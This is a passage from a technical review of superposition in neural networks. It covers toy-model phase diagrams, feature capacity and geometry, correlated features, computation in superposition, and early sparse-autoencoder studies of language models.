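For equally important features, this loss is always less than the p/3 from dropping one feature. It is also less than the opposed pair's p²/3 when p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.8, the loss is 0.11 for the aligned weights, 0.21 for the opposed pair and 0.27 for dropping one feature. The aligned weights therefore have the lowest loss of the three at the tip of the sharing region, where both features are common and equally important.

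This advantage depends on leaving out the bias. With a bias, a network that drops one feature can output that feature's average strength, p/2, instead of 0. Its loss then falls to p/3 − p²/4, the same as for the aligned weights. The aligned solution is a minimum of the simplified problem, but it matters less for the full toy model.

McGrath's calculation also shows that in part of the diagram, the best weights move smoothly between dropping the second feature and storing an opposed pair, with no sharp border. This explains the blur in the trained networks. The change between the opposed and aligned solutions, however, appears to be abrupt. For some values of p and I, the loss has two separate minima, and the better one can be much harder to reach in training, so a trained network may end up in the worse one.

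### Dimensions as a budget

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replicated the phase diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, then developed a more general account of why features share. They treated dimensions as a limited budget and defined the share that a feature receives, its capacity, as

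Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others, and they set it to 0 for a feature that the network drops. Each member of an opposed pair has 1/2, and each of three directions at 120 degrees has 2/3. The capacities can never add up to more than m. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name feature dimensionality.

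The best allocation depends on how much a little more capacity for each feature would reduce the loss. If returns diminish, the loss is lowest when capacity is divided so that a little more would help every sharing feature equally, whereas if returns increase, it is lowest when some features get a full dimension and others get nothing. In either case, a sufficiently important feature gets a full dimension and a sufficiently unimportant one gets none.

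To make this exact, Scherlis and colleagues used a model that squares its hidden values instead of applying a ReLU. Its task is to calculate a single number, the weighted sum of the squared features, so it has to compute something from the features rather than merely store them. The features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and vᵢ is the weight of feature i in the target. The expected loss is

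(k − 1) Σ(|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

with the second sum again over pairs of different features. The number k is the fourth moment, the average of xᵢ⁴. It is large for a feature that is usually close to zero but occasionally far from it, and it is exactly 3 for a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A larger k makes representing features more valuable relative to avoiding interference.

If k is 3 or less, sharing never helps, so the network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest. If k is above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. With two features and one dimension, the second feature shares the dimension when its importance relative to the first is between 2/(k − 1) and (k − 1)/2.

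Suppose a feature is present with probability p and, when present, its strength is spread evenly between −1 and 1. After rescaling to a variance of 1, its fourth moment is 1.8/p, so sharing is possible only if p is below 0.6. At p = 0.5, the second feature shares the dimension if it is between 0.77 and 1.3 times as important as the first. At p = 0.05, the range is about 0.06 to 17.5. A feature a tenth as important as the other is ignored at p = 0.5 but shares the dimension at p = 0.05, as in the ReLU calculation.

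In this model, rarity leads features to share dimensions because it raises the fourth moment. A feature that is always present, but usually weak and occasionally very strong, can also have a fourth moment above 3. That threshold applies to the quadratic model and may not hold for a network with a different nonlinearity or loss.

Scherlis and colleagues compared their own model with the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, using ReLU, GeLU and squaring. All versions of their own model kept some of the general pattern, with an abrupt change from ignoring a feature to giving it a full dimension when features were common, and a region of sharing when they were rare. But within that region capacity rose smoothly from 0 to 1, whereas in the storage model it stayed close to 1/2 over a wide area, as expected from opposed pairs.

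The number of dimensions also mattered. When the storage model had to fit six features into three dimensions, even a feature orders of magnitude more important than the others could share a dimension. This did not happen when the model had five dimensions for the six features. Even in toy models, then, the most important features don't always keep their own dimensions.

### The same network with 10,000 features

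These diagrams all describe networks with a handful of features, and it was unclear whether the borders would look the same with many more. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU model with 10,000 equally important features, an average of 50 of which were present in each input, and varied the number of dimensions.

In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the network became wider, the represented group grew until it included every feature. This growth was continuous, unlike the jump between fixed solutions in the two-feature diagram. At every width tested, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

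The width needed to fit all n features grows roughly as E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of features present at once. It therefore depends mainly on how many features are present together and only weakly on the total number. Elhage and colleagues had derived a lower bound of the same form from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements.

The contrast between p and p² reappears at this scale. Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and the loss grows in proportion to E. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference. It grows approximately as E² and falls in inverse proportion to the width.

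### What Elhage and colleagues expected to generalize

The phase diagram appeared to include a region without superposition, so Elhage and colleagues thought it might be possible to push a network into that region. This was easy in the toy models. Adding a penalty on the size of the hidden activations eliminated superposition, although it raised the loss. They expected a large rise in loss in language models, where many features are extremely rare and sharing dimensions should be especially useful.

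Predicting where a real network falls on the diagram would require knowing how often its features occur and how much each one matters. Elhage and colleagues listed estimating both as an open problem. They also did not know whether superposition would decline, stay constant or increase as models grew.

"Toy Models of Superposition" defends the relevance of its models mainly by pointing out that their results agree with earlier observations of real networks. Real networks contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single feature, and a version of the toy model with a nonlinearity on its hidden layer produced the same mixture. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, which would fit the toy results if later layers represent more specific features, which occur less often. Neurons in the first MLP layer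 of language models are especially polysemantic, perhaps because that layer has to distinguish many rare cases, such as the word "die" in different languages.

All of these observations were known before the toy models existed, so they are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be. The last two also rely on assumptions about how rare the features are, and nobody had measured their rarity.

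Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition itself and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons would probably generalize to real networks. They thought the link they had found between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network makes mistakes, might generalize too. They were much less certain about the training dynamics and the geometry of the features, whose regular shapes seemed to them almost "too elegant to be true".

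## Shapes, correlated features and computation in the toy model

The regular shapes appeared when all features were equally important, equally rare and independent. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on unequal and correlated features, followed some of them through training, and added a nonlinearity to the hidden layer. Each experiment suggests something researchers could look for in a large model.

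### Fractions of a dimension

An equivalent formula for a feature's dimensionality, which the previous section called capacity, is

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum again includes feature i itself.

If all directions have length 1, the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom adds up the squared overlaps. In a pentagon, for example, each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two features beyond them. The squares add up to 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. The same calculation works for other shapes:

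| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared overlaps | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 0.11 = 1.33 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.65 = 2.5 | 2/5 |

The main experiment had n = 400 equally important features and m = 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks at many values of p and plotted the average number of dimensions per stored feature. As features became rarer, this average fell, but it levelled off at 1 and again at 1/2. At the second plateau, which covered a wide range of p, the features formed opposed pairs. The exact sizes mattered little as long as there were far more features than dimensions. In that case, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored.

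The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, and at 0 for features that the network had dropped. The first four fractions match the shapes in the table. The fifth, 3/8, matches the square antiprism, whose eight corners form two parallel squares, one rotated 45 degrees relative to the other.

All of these shapes fit into three dimensions or fewer, although the hidden layer had 30. The layer had split into small perpendicular subspaces, with one shape in each. For instance, when five features shared three dimensions, three of them formed a triangle and the other two formed an opposed pair along the remaining dimension. Each feature in the triangle got 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair got 1/2, which adds up to three dimensions (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3). An even split would have given each feature 3/5, but there was no cluster at that value.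 Features in different subspaces cannot interfere with each other, so this arrangement makes it less likely that several interfering features are present at once.

Several of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electric charges on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. Elhage and colleagues derived the connection from the loss for inputs with a single feature. If all stored features have length 1 and equal importance, and the biases are zero, the benefit of storing them is fixed. Only the interference can still vary:

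Σ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

Minimizing this sum means spacing points on a sphere, as in the Thomson problem, but with a penalty only for pairs less than 90 degrees apart. This helps explain the plateau at 1/2. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and m opposed pairs reach that limit. With more features than that, some positive interference is unavoidable.

### One large group instead of many small ones

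Scherlis and colleagues showed that these shapes depend on the model. They proved that whenever the features' capacities add up to the number of dimensions, the features divide into blocks that are perpendicular to one another. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues formed many small blocks, while in the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, all features that shared dimensions belonged to one large block.

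Small blocks limit how the network can divide its dimensions among features, because the capacities within a block must add up to a whole number. But they let the network scale the directions in each block independently. One large block allows any division of capacity, but ties the length of each direction to the capacity of its feature. In the quadratic model this constraint does not increase the loss, because the loss is lowest when squared length is proportional to capacity.

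The difference matters for interpretability because an analyst could choose axes that each mix only a few features when the blocks are small, but every choice of axes mixes many features when there is one large block. A large model without pentagons could therefore still use superposition.

### Unequal features

Real features differ in how often they occur, so Elhage and colleagues tested what happens to a pentagon when one of its features becomes more or less common. The other four were each present on 5 per cent of inputs. They moved away from the fifth feature as it became more common and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two opposed pairs that left out the fifth feature.

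The losses of the two arrangements cross at that point, as they do at the borders of the phase diagram. Training often failed to find the better arrangement, so the team trained several networks at each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss. Developers usually train a large model only once, so even if its best arrangement changed abruptly at some frequency, the trained model's arrangement might not change with it.

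### Correlated and anticorrelated features

Features can also depend on one another. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same pictures, while some features almost never occur together. Elhage and colleagues imitated the first case with sets of features that were always present or absent together, though their strengths varied independently. They imitated the second with sets in which at most one feature was present at a time.

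With two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, training made the members of each pair perpendicular. With three pairs, this arrangement no longer fit, and the members of each pair ended up side by side. When features were more common, the two features in a pair, a and b, merged, and the network stored only their sum. Scaled to (a + b)/√2, this sum is the pair's first principal component. Anticorrelated features pointed in opposite directions.

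The two-feature calculation from the previous section explains much of this order. An opposed pair causes errors only when both features are present, which never happens for anticorrelated features. For fully correlated features it happens with probability p instead of p². If two equally important, fully correlated features have to share one dimension and there is no bias, the expected losses are:

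| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Drop one feature | p/3 |
| Opposed pair | p/3 |
| Merge the features | p/12 |

An opposed pair is therefore no better than dropping a feature, while merging the two features causes only a quarter as much loss. The merged representation doesn't distinguish the two features, but it still encodes their joint presence and average strength.

The number of pairs that merged depended on how rare the features were. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, none merged when p was below about 0.05, and the six features formed a hexagon. One pair merged when p was between about 0.05 and 0.15, two merged between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three merged above 0.25. Merged features would be a problem for anyone trying to list a model's features, because the model would have no separate directions for them.

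In a larger network, with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were almost perpendicular, and the overlaps were between sets. On inputs that contained only one of the sets, the network therefore behaved almost as if it had no superposition. If large models do the same, researchers could study their behavior on a narrow subject with methods that assume perpendicular directions, such as principal component analysis. Elhage and colleagues warned that this would not be enough for safety, which requires claims about all inputs.

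The correlations also affect which features share a neuron. If correlations in the data determine the pairing, separately trained models should tend to mix the same features. Researchers then couldn't rely on comparing models to detect mixed neurons, as they could if unrelated features were paired at random and each model had different mixtures.

These results come from a few small networks, and the order of preference does not always hold. Prieto and colleagues later found that correlated features formed clusters and rings under other training conditions.

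### Jumps during training

Elhage and colleagues also tracked the dimensionality of every feature during a training run in which all features ended up in opposed pairs. Individual features jumped from one fraction to another, sometimes swapping places, instead of drifting smoothly towards 1/2. The loss dropped suddenly when these jumps happened.

A second run had two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions. Training went through distinct stages, each visible in both the loss curve and the arrangement of the features. The network first learned a linear solution similar to principal component analysis. By the end, the features formed an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. Other runs reached the octahedron by different routes.

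McGrath's calculation for two features suggests that the jumps occur because the loss can have several separate minima, and a feature may move suddenly from one to another. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many such jumps, each too small to see. This would be hard to test from the loss curve alone, because the sum of many tiny jumps looks the same as a smooth decline.

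### Neurons in the hidden layer

Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer gives it a privileged basis, and therefore neurons:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each row of W now shows which features one neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues used ten features and five neurons, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before. These networks were hard to train, so at each sparsity level the team trained 1,000 of them and examined the best.

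When p was above about 0.5, each neuron responded to a single feature. Between about 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features kept their own neurons, while the next three shared the remaining two. One of these features activated both neurons, and the other two activated one neuron each. Below about 0.04, each of the ten features had its own pair of neurons, which used all ten pairs that five neurons can form.

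The same network can contain both neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. Even among the mixed neurons, each feature corresponds to a small set of neurons rather than to an arbitrary direction.

This version of the toy model has a serious weakness because its task is still to copy the input, and a ReLU does not help with copying. When the hidden neurons had biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons active and made the ReLU irrelevant. Without biases, a network with enough features imitated a bias by averaging over many features. To study neurons properly, Elhage and colleagues needed a task that requires the nonlinearity.

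### Absolute values

They chose the absolute value. Each feature now has a strength between −1 and 1, and the network has to output that strength without its sign. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, since

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The network uses separate weights for its input and output, and applies a bias and a ReLU to the output. With three features and six neurons, it learned to compute the absolute values exactly, using two neurons for each feature. The larger experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute exact absolute values for only 20 features. Each feature was 80 per cent as important as the one before.

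At p = 1 and p = 0.3, every neuron responded to a single feature. At p = 0.1 a few neurons were slightly mixed, and at p = 0.03 a small number were highly mixed and responded to features of low importance. At p = 0.001 all of them were highly mixed. At intermediate values, the neurons for the most important features tended to respond to a single feature.

Many neurons in the toy model had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller ones. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from the primary feature, while its weaker activations have several causes. The SoLU study had found the same pattern in language models a few months earlier, so this was not a new prediction. But the toy model also links the strength of each response to the weights, a link that researchers could check in a large model.

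Elhage and colleagues traced how the network limited interference in one case. Suppose that a neuron handles the positive side of feature a and the negative side of feature b. The simplest choice is to give both features input weights of the same size, 1 and −1, and output weights of 1. Each feature then interferes with the other at full strength. The trained network instead used weights like these:

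neuron = ReLU(2a − ½b)

|a| receives ½ × neuron

|b| receives 2 × neuron

If b = −1 and a is absent, the neuron's value is ½. The output for |b| is correctly 1, and the output for |a| wrongly receives only 0.25. If a = 1 and b is absent, the neuron's value is 2. The output for |a| is correct, but the output for |b| wrongly receives 4, so the network has moved nearly all the interference onto that output.

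A second neuron then strongly reduces the output for |b| whenever a is positive. This makes the sum negative, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. Together, the two neurons replace harmful positive interference with negative interference that does little damage. The motif appeared twice in the network the team examined, which had only a little superposition. The team did not explain the heavily mixed networks in the same detail.

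### How much a layer can compute

Storing a feature is easier than computing a new one. Adler and Shavit (2024) put bounds on the difference in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. In their main task, each input feature is either on or off, and each output is the AND of two inputs, so it is on only if both are. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition. Adler and Shavit proved that a network with F outputs needs at least on the order of √(F log F) neurons.

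The core of the proof is a counting argument. The F outputs can come in F! different orders, and a network design that can produce any of them must encode the order in its weights, which takes about F log F bits. A layer that maps m neurons to m neurons has m² weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight, m² must be at least on the order of F log F. The bound still holds if the network makes some mistakes.

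The bound implies that m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs, which is about ten million for 10,000 neurons if we ignore the constant factor. By contrast, the number of features that a layer can only store, without computing them, grows exponentially with its width.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the bound. It needs on the order of √F log F neurons, makes no errors when at most two inputs are on, and can be stacked to any depth. One of its techniques sends the inputs for each output to a set of neurons assigned to that output, and these sets overlap. Later work found signs of this technique in small networks trained on similar tasks.

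The limit applies to designs that can compute any list of ANDs. Shi and colleagues point out that a network built for one fixed task can be smaller. Hänni and colleagues, for example, designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of those inputs are on. One reads a pair's AND by averaging the neurons connected to both inputs. If each input has its own neuron, the required width grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs, however, that is about 25 billion before any constant factor, so the theorem gives no useful estimate for a real layer.

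Hänni and colleagues also showed that suitable random networks already contain readable ANDs of their inputs. Finding such a function in a large model therefore does not show that the model learned it or uses it.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Training did find them in the absolute-value network, for example, but *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of the pairwise AND task, objects that this network's hidden layer was narrower than its input. This makes it hard to distinguish computation in superposition, which depends on sparse inputs, from a network squeezing many computations into few neurons. The network's sharing of neurons did depend on sparsity, however, since every neuron was still clean at p = 0.3.

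A later toy model led to a longer dispute. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. A network without superposition could compute 50 of these exactly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than such a network would, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. But Braun and colleagues already suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than it should if the network were computing in superposition.

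Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network stored its inputs along 100 fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions overlapped slightly, so the stream carried a slightly mixed copy of the inputs to the output. To correct for this, the neurons had to produce

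y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the unwanted mixing. Part of the task was therefore linear, and the network could lower its loss by fitting that part.

When Bhagat and colleagues continued training a network without the M it had learned with, it lost its advantage and quickly returned to the loss of the simple solution. Over a range of small values, more mixing produced a larger advantage. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain how the network worked, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. Still, removing M tests the claim directly, because a network that computed all 100 functions should keep its advantage without the mixing.

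Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the mixing and changed the loss. The network learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest when trained on the usual squared error, but learned all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried had the same effect.

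An example shows why the exponent matters. Suppose a network can have either an error of 1 on half its outputs and none on the rest, or an error of 0.7 on every output. The average squared errors are almost equal, at 0.5 and 0.49, but the average fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.24, so the second option is clearly better by that measure.

In the trained network, each feature activated a particular set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. The output weights read each feature from roughly the same neurons it activated. To test this explanation, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature's output was then the strongest. The best solutions without superposition had at least 26 times the trained network's loss.

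This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but weaker evidence about language models, which train on neither of these losses. Squared error does not always prevent neurons from sharing computations, since the absolute-value network used it too. The results may differ because the absolute-value network had a bias and a ReLU on its output, which could remove small interference, while the 50-neuron network's outputs were plain weighted sums.

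### Predictions for large models

If large models resemble the toy models, researchers should find the following:

1. Layers store more features than they have dimensions, in a form that can be read back.
2. Common and important features tend to have their own dimensions, while rarer or less important ones share.
3. MLP layers contain both clean and mixed neurons. Many mixed neurons respond strongly to one primary feature and weakly to several others.
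4. Feature dimensionalities cluster at a few fractions, especially 1/2, because features form small groups in perpendicular subspaces. The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues predicts one large group instead.
5. Features that often occur together are perpendicular. Where there is too little room for this, they are side by side or merged. Features that rarely occur together point in opposite directions.
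6. On inputs about a narrow subject, the features present are nearly perpendicular to one another, even if the layer as a whole is in superposition.
7. On ordinary inputs, most interference is negative or small enough for a bias and a nonlinearity to remove. Deliberately chosen inputs can still exploit it: in the toy model, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed.
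8. As a feature's frequency or importance changes, or as the layer becomes wider, the way the model stores the feature changes abruptly.
9. During training, individual features jump between arrangements, even when the overall loss falls smoothly.
10. MLP layers compute more functions than they have neurons, and later layers use the results.

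## Sparse dictionaries on language models, 2022 to 2024

To test these predictions in a language model, researchers first had to find its features. Between 2022 and 2024, many used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks used to find overlapping directions in a larger network's activations. The results are now dated, because the models are several generations old and researchers later found faults in the method. But they were the first large body of evidence on whether real language models store more features than they have dimensions.

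### Clean neurons by design

Anthropic's researchers had hoped that a model trained without superposition would have monosemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that individual neurons could be polysemantic even in models trained to have only one neuron active at a time, a constraint that rules out superposition.

Suppose, for example, that a model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines a different next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must otherwise split its probability equally among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about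 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models. They turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary models after training.

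### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

f = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are biases. Each entry of f is a latent. Column i of D, written dᵢ, is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Apart from the bias c, the reconstruction is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, the form activations should have if features are directions.

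The encoder applies weighted sums, a bias and a ReLU, as the readout in the toy model did. Unlike the toy model, which compressed known features, a sparse autoencoder has to find the features from activations that are already compressed.

Training minimizes

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents and is weighted by λ. The columns of D are usually fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

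The penalty is needed because many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations. Suppose that only the second of the three features at 120 degrees from the first section is present, at strength 1. The activation vector is then (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary whose latents point left, right, up and down can rebuild this vector exactly, but it needs two active latents with a total activity of 1.37. A dictionary that contains the feature's own direction needs only one latent, with an activity of 1. If features usually appear alone, the penalty favours the dictionary that matches them.

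The same penalty makes the latents too small. Suppose a feature is present at strength a, and one latent f with exactly the right direction has to represent it. The loss is

(a − f)² + λf.

Its slope is zero when −2(a − f) + λ = 0, so the best value is f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature at strength 2 comes out as 1.5. If a is less than λ/2, the best value is 0 and the feature disappears from the reconstruction. Every remaining feature loses λ/2, so weak ones lose a larger share of their strength.

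Researchers later found ways to avoid this shrinkage. A top-k autoencoder has no L1 penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values (3, 0.2, 1.1, 0.4) become (3, 0, 1.1, 0), and the two largest keep their full size. A gated autoencoder computes separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first computation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that top-k autoencoders reconstructed activations better than standard ones at the same sparsity, and about as well as gated ones.

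Another common problem is dead latents, which no longer activate on any input. A ReLU passes no training signal back to a unit whose output is zero, so a dead latent usually stays dead. Bricken and colleagues periodically redirected these latents towards inputs the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) used a method about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, so that it would not recover features the model itself cannot access.

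### A test with known features

Sparse autoencoders first succeeded on synthetic data similar to the toy model's. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) placed 512 features along random directions in 256 dimensions. Each vector contained five features on average, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder received only the resulting vectors.

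To measure how well the autoencoder recovered the features, the researchers found the highest cosine similarity between each feature and any dictionary direction, then averaged these values. A perfect dictionary would score 1. The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely over a nearly tenfold range of penalties, which slightly surprised the researchers. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than the number of features also worked well.

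When the sparsity penalty was too weak, the reconstruction error was low but the dictionary contained the wrong features. In language models, researchers can measure the reconstruction error but don't know the true features, so they can't tell from a low error alone whether the dictionary is right.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge therefore looked for signs of success that they could check without knowing the true features. For example, dead latents appeared when the dictionary was larger than the number of features or the sparsity penalty was too strong. Two dictionaries of different sizes also agreed most closely when the smaller one was the right size, because dictionaries that recover the true features learn the same ones, while those that fail can do so in many different ways.

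These signs were much less clear in a real model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters. The similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, and no latents died even in a dictionary of more than 100,000. Taken at face value, the lack of dead latents meant that a layer with 1,024 neurons held more than 100,000 features. The researchers presented this figure as very weak evidence, and one of them later regretted publishing it because readers had made too much of it.

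*A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023) attributed the mismatch between the language model and synthetic results to autoencoders that had not trained for long enough. Results from a tiny language model with 64 neurons per MLP layer looked much more like the synthetic ones. The update very tentatively estimated that one layer of this model had between 512 and 1,024 features. About 600 were easy to label, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

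*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reproduced the synthetic result, but the method's success depends on the data. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) describes networks in which each feature was present about half the time. Autoencoders trained on their activations learned combinations of features instead of the individual features, regardless of the penalty's strength.

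The L1 penalty is one reason to expect this. If two features with perpendicular directions are both present at strength 1, two separate latents have a total activity of 2, but a single latent for the combination has only √2, or about 1.41. Training with the penalty therefore recovers the true features only if they appear separately often enough. Researchers still use synthetic data to study such failures. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a standard test with about 16,000 known features, including correlated features and hierarchies.

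### Dedicated and shared neurons

While some researchers were developing autoencoders, others looked for superposition directly in neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose more than 100 features, such as "this text is French", and trained probes to detect them. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a feature is present. They limited each probe to at most k neurons and varied k to estimate how many neurons were needed to detect each feature.

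Some features seemed to have their own neuron. These features were mostly properties of a whole passage, such as its language, and their neurons were mostly in the middle layers. One neuron responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting a French neuron in the smallest model to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent and left other languages almost unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 0.2 per cent.

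Early layers gave a different result. The team searched for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For each compound, they found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from other pairs containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Three of them all responded to "social security", but their other responses mostly differed. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase in the data.

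This fits the toy model well, because only one pair of words can end at a given token. Features for different word pairs therefore never occur together, and they can share neurons with little interference. Gurnee and colleagues also worked out that a network that detects many word pairs in superposition should have large input weights and large negative biases. They found this combination mainly in early layers, and concluded that the first quarter of MLP layers used substantially more superposition than the rest.

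The probes covered only 21 compound words, far fewer than the number of neurons, so they could not establish how many features a layer held. A feature that needs several neurons may be a combination of simpler features. For example, a model could represent "living female footballer" with separate dedicated neurons for being alive, being female and playing football, without any superposition. The team also could not prove that the apparently dedicated neurons had only one meaning, because those neurons might also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

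### Scoring explanations automatically

Unlike a probe, which can find only the features a researcher thinks to look for, an autoencoder returns thousands of unlabeled latents, too many for people to interpret by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published an automated method for explaining neurons, which others soon applied to latents. One language model reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A language model then uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

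They applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. More than 1,000 neurons, a small share, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. A low score might mean that the neuron is polysemantic or that the explaining model missed a subtle pattern.

High scores can also mislead when an explanation is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well, because the test contained too few cases in which "stop" appeared and the latent was inactive. This problem grows with the size of the dictionary, as latents become more specific.

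Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used these scores to compare latents with other directions in the residual streams of two small Pythia models. They scored 150 directions of each kind. Latents scored far higher than the stream's own coordinates, random directions and principal components. They also scored higher than directions from independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, but this advantage was gone by layer 4. In the last layer, latents scored hardly better than the alternatives.

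The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates were unlikely to have clear meanings. MLP neurons were a fairer baseline for dictionary latents. Many latents trained on MLP layers were more interpretable than neurons, but many others were dead. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to score. These dictionaries had fewer usable directions than the layer had dimensions, so they were not evidence of superposition.

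Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents affect what the model does. They used sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They ran the model on one sentence while replacing some of its latents with their values from a version with a different name. Replacing a fairly small number of latents moved the predictions towards the other name. Getting the same change with principal components meant replacing more of them.

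But the reconstructions lost a lot of information. Replacing the stream in one layer of the smaller model with its reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among.

### One layer and 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. The model was small enough that they could calculate each latent's effect on next-token probabilities almost directly. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 latents, of which 168 were dead and 292 were active on less than one token in a million.

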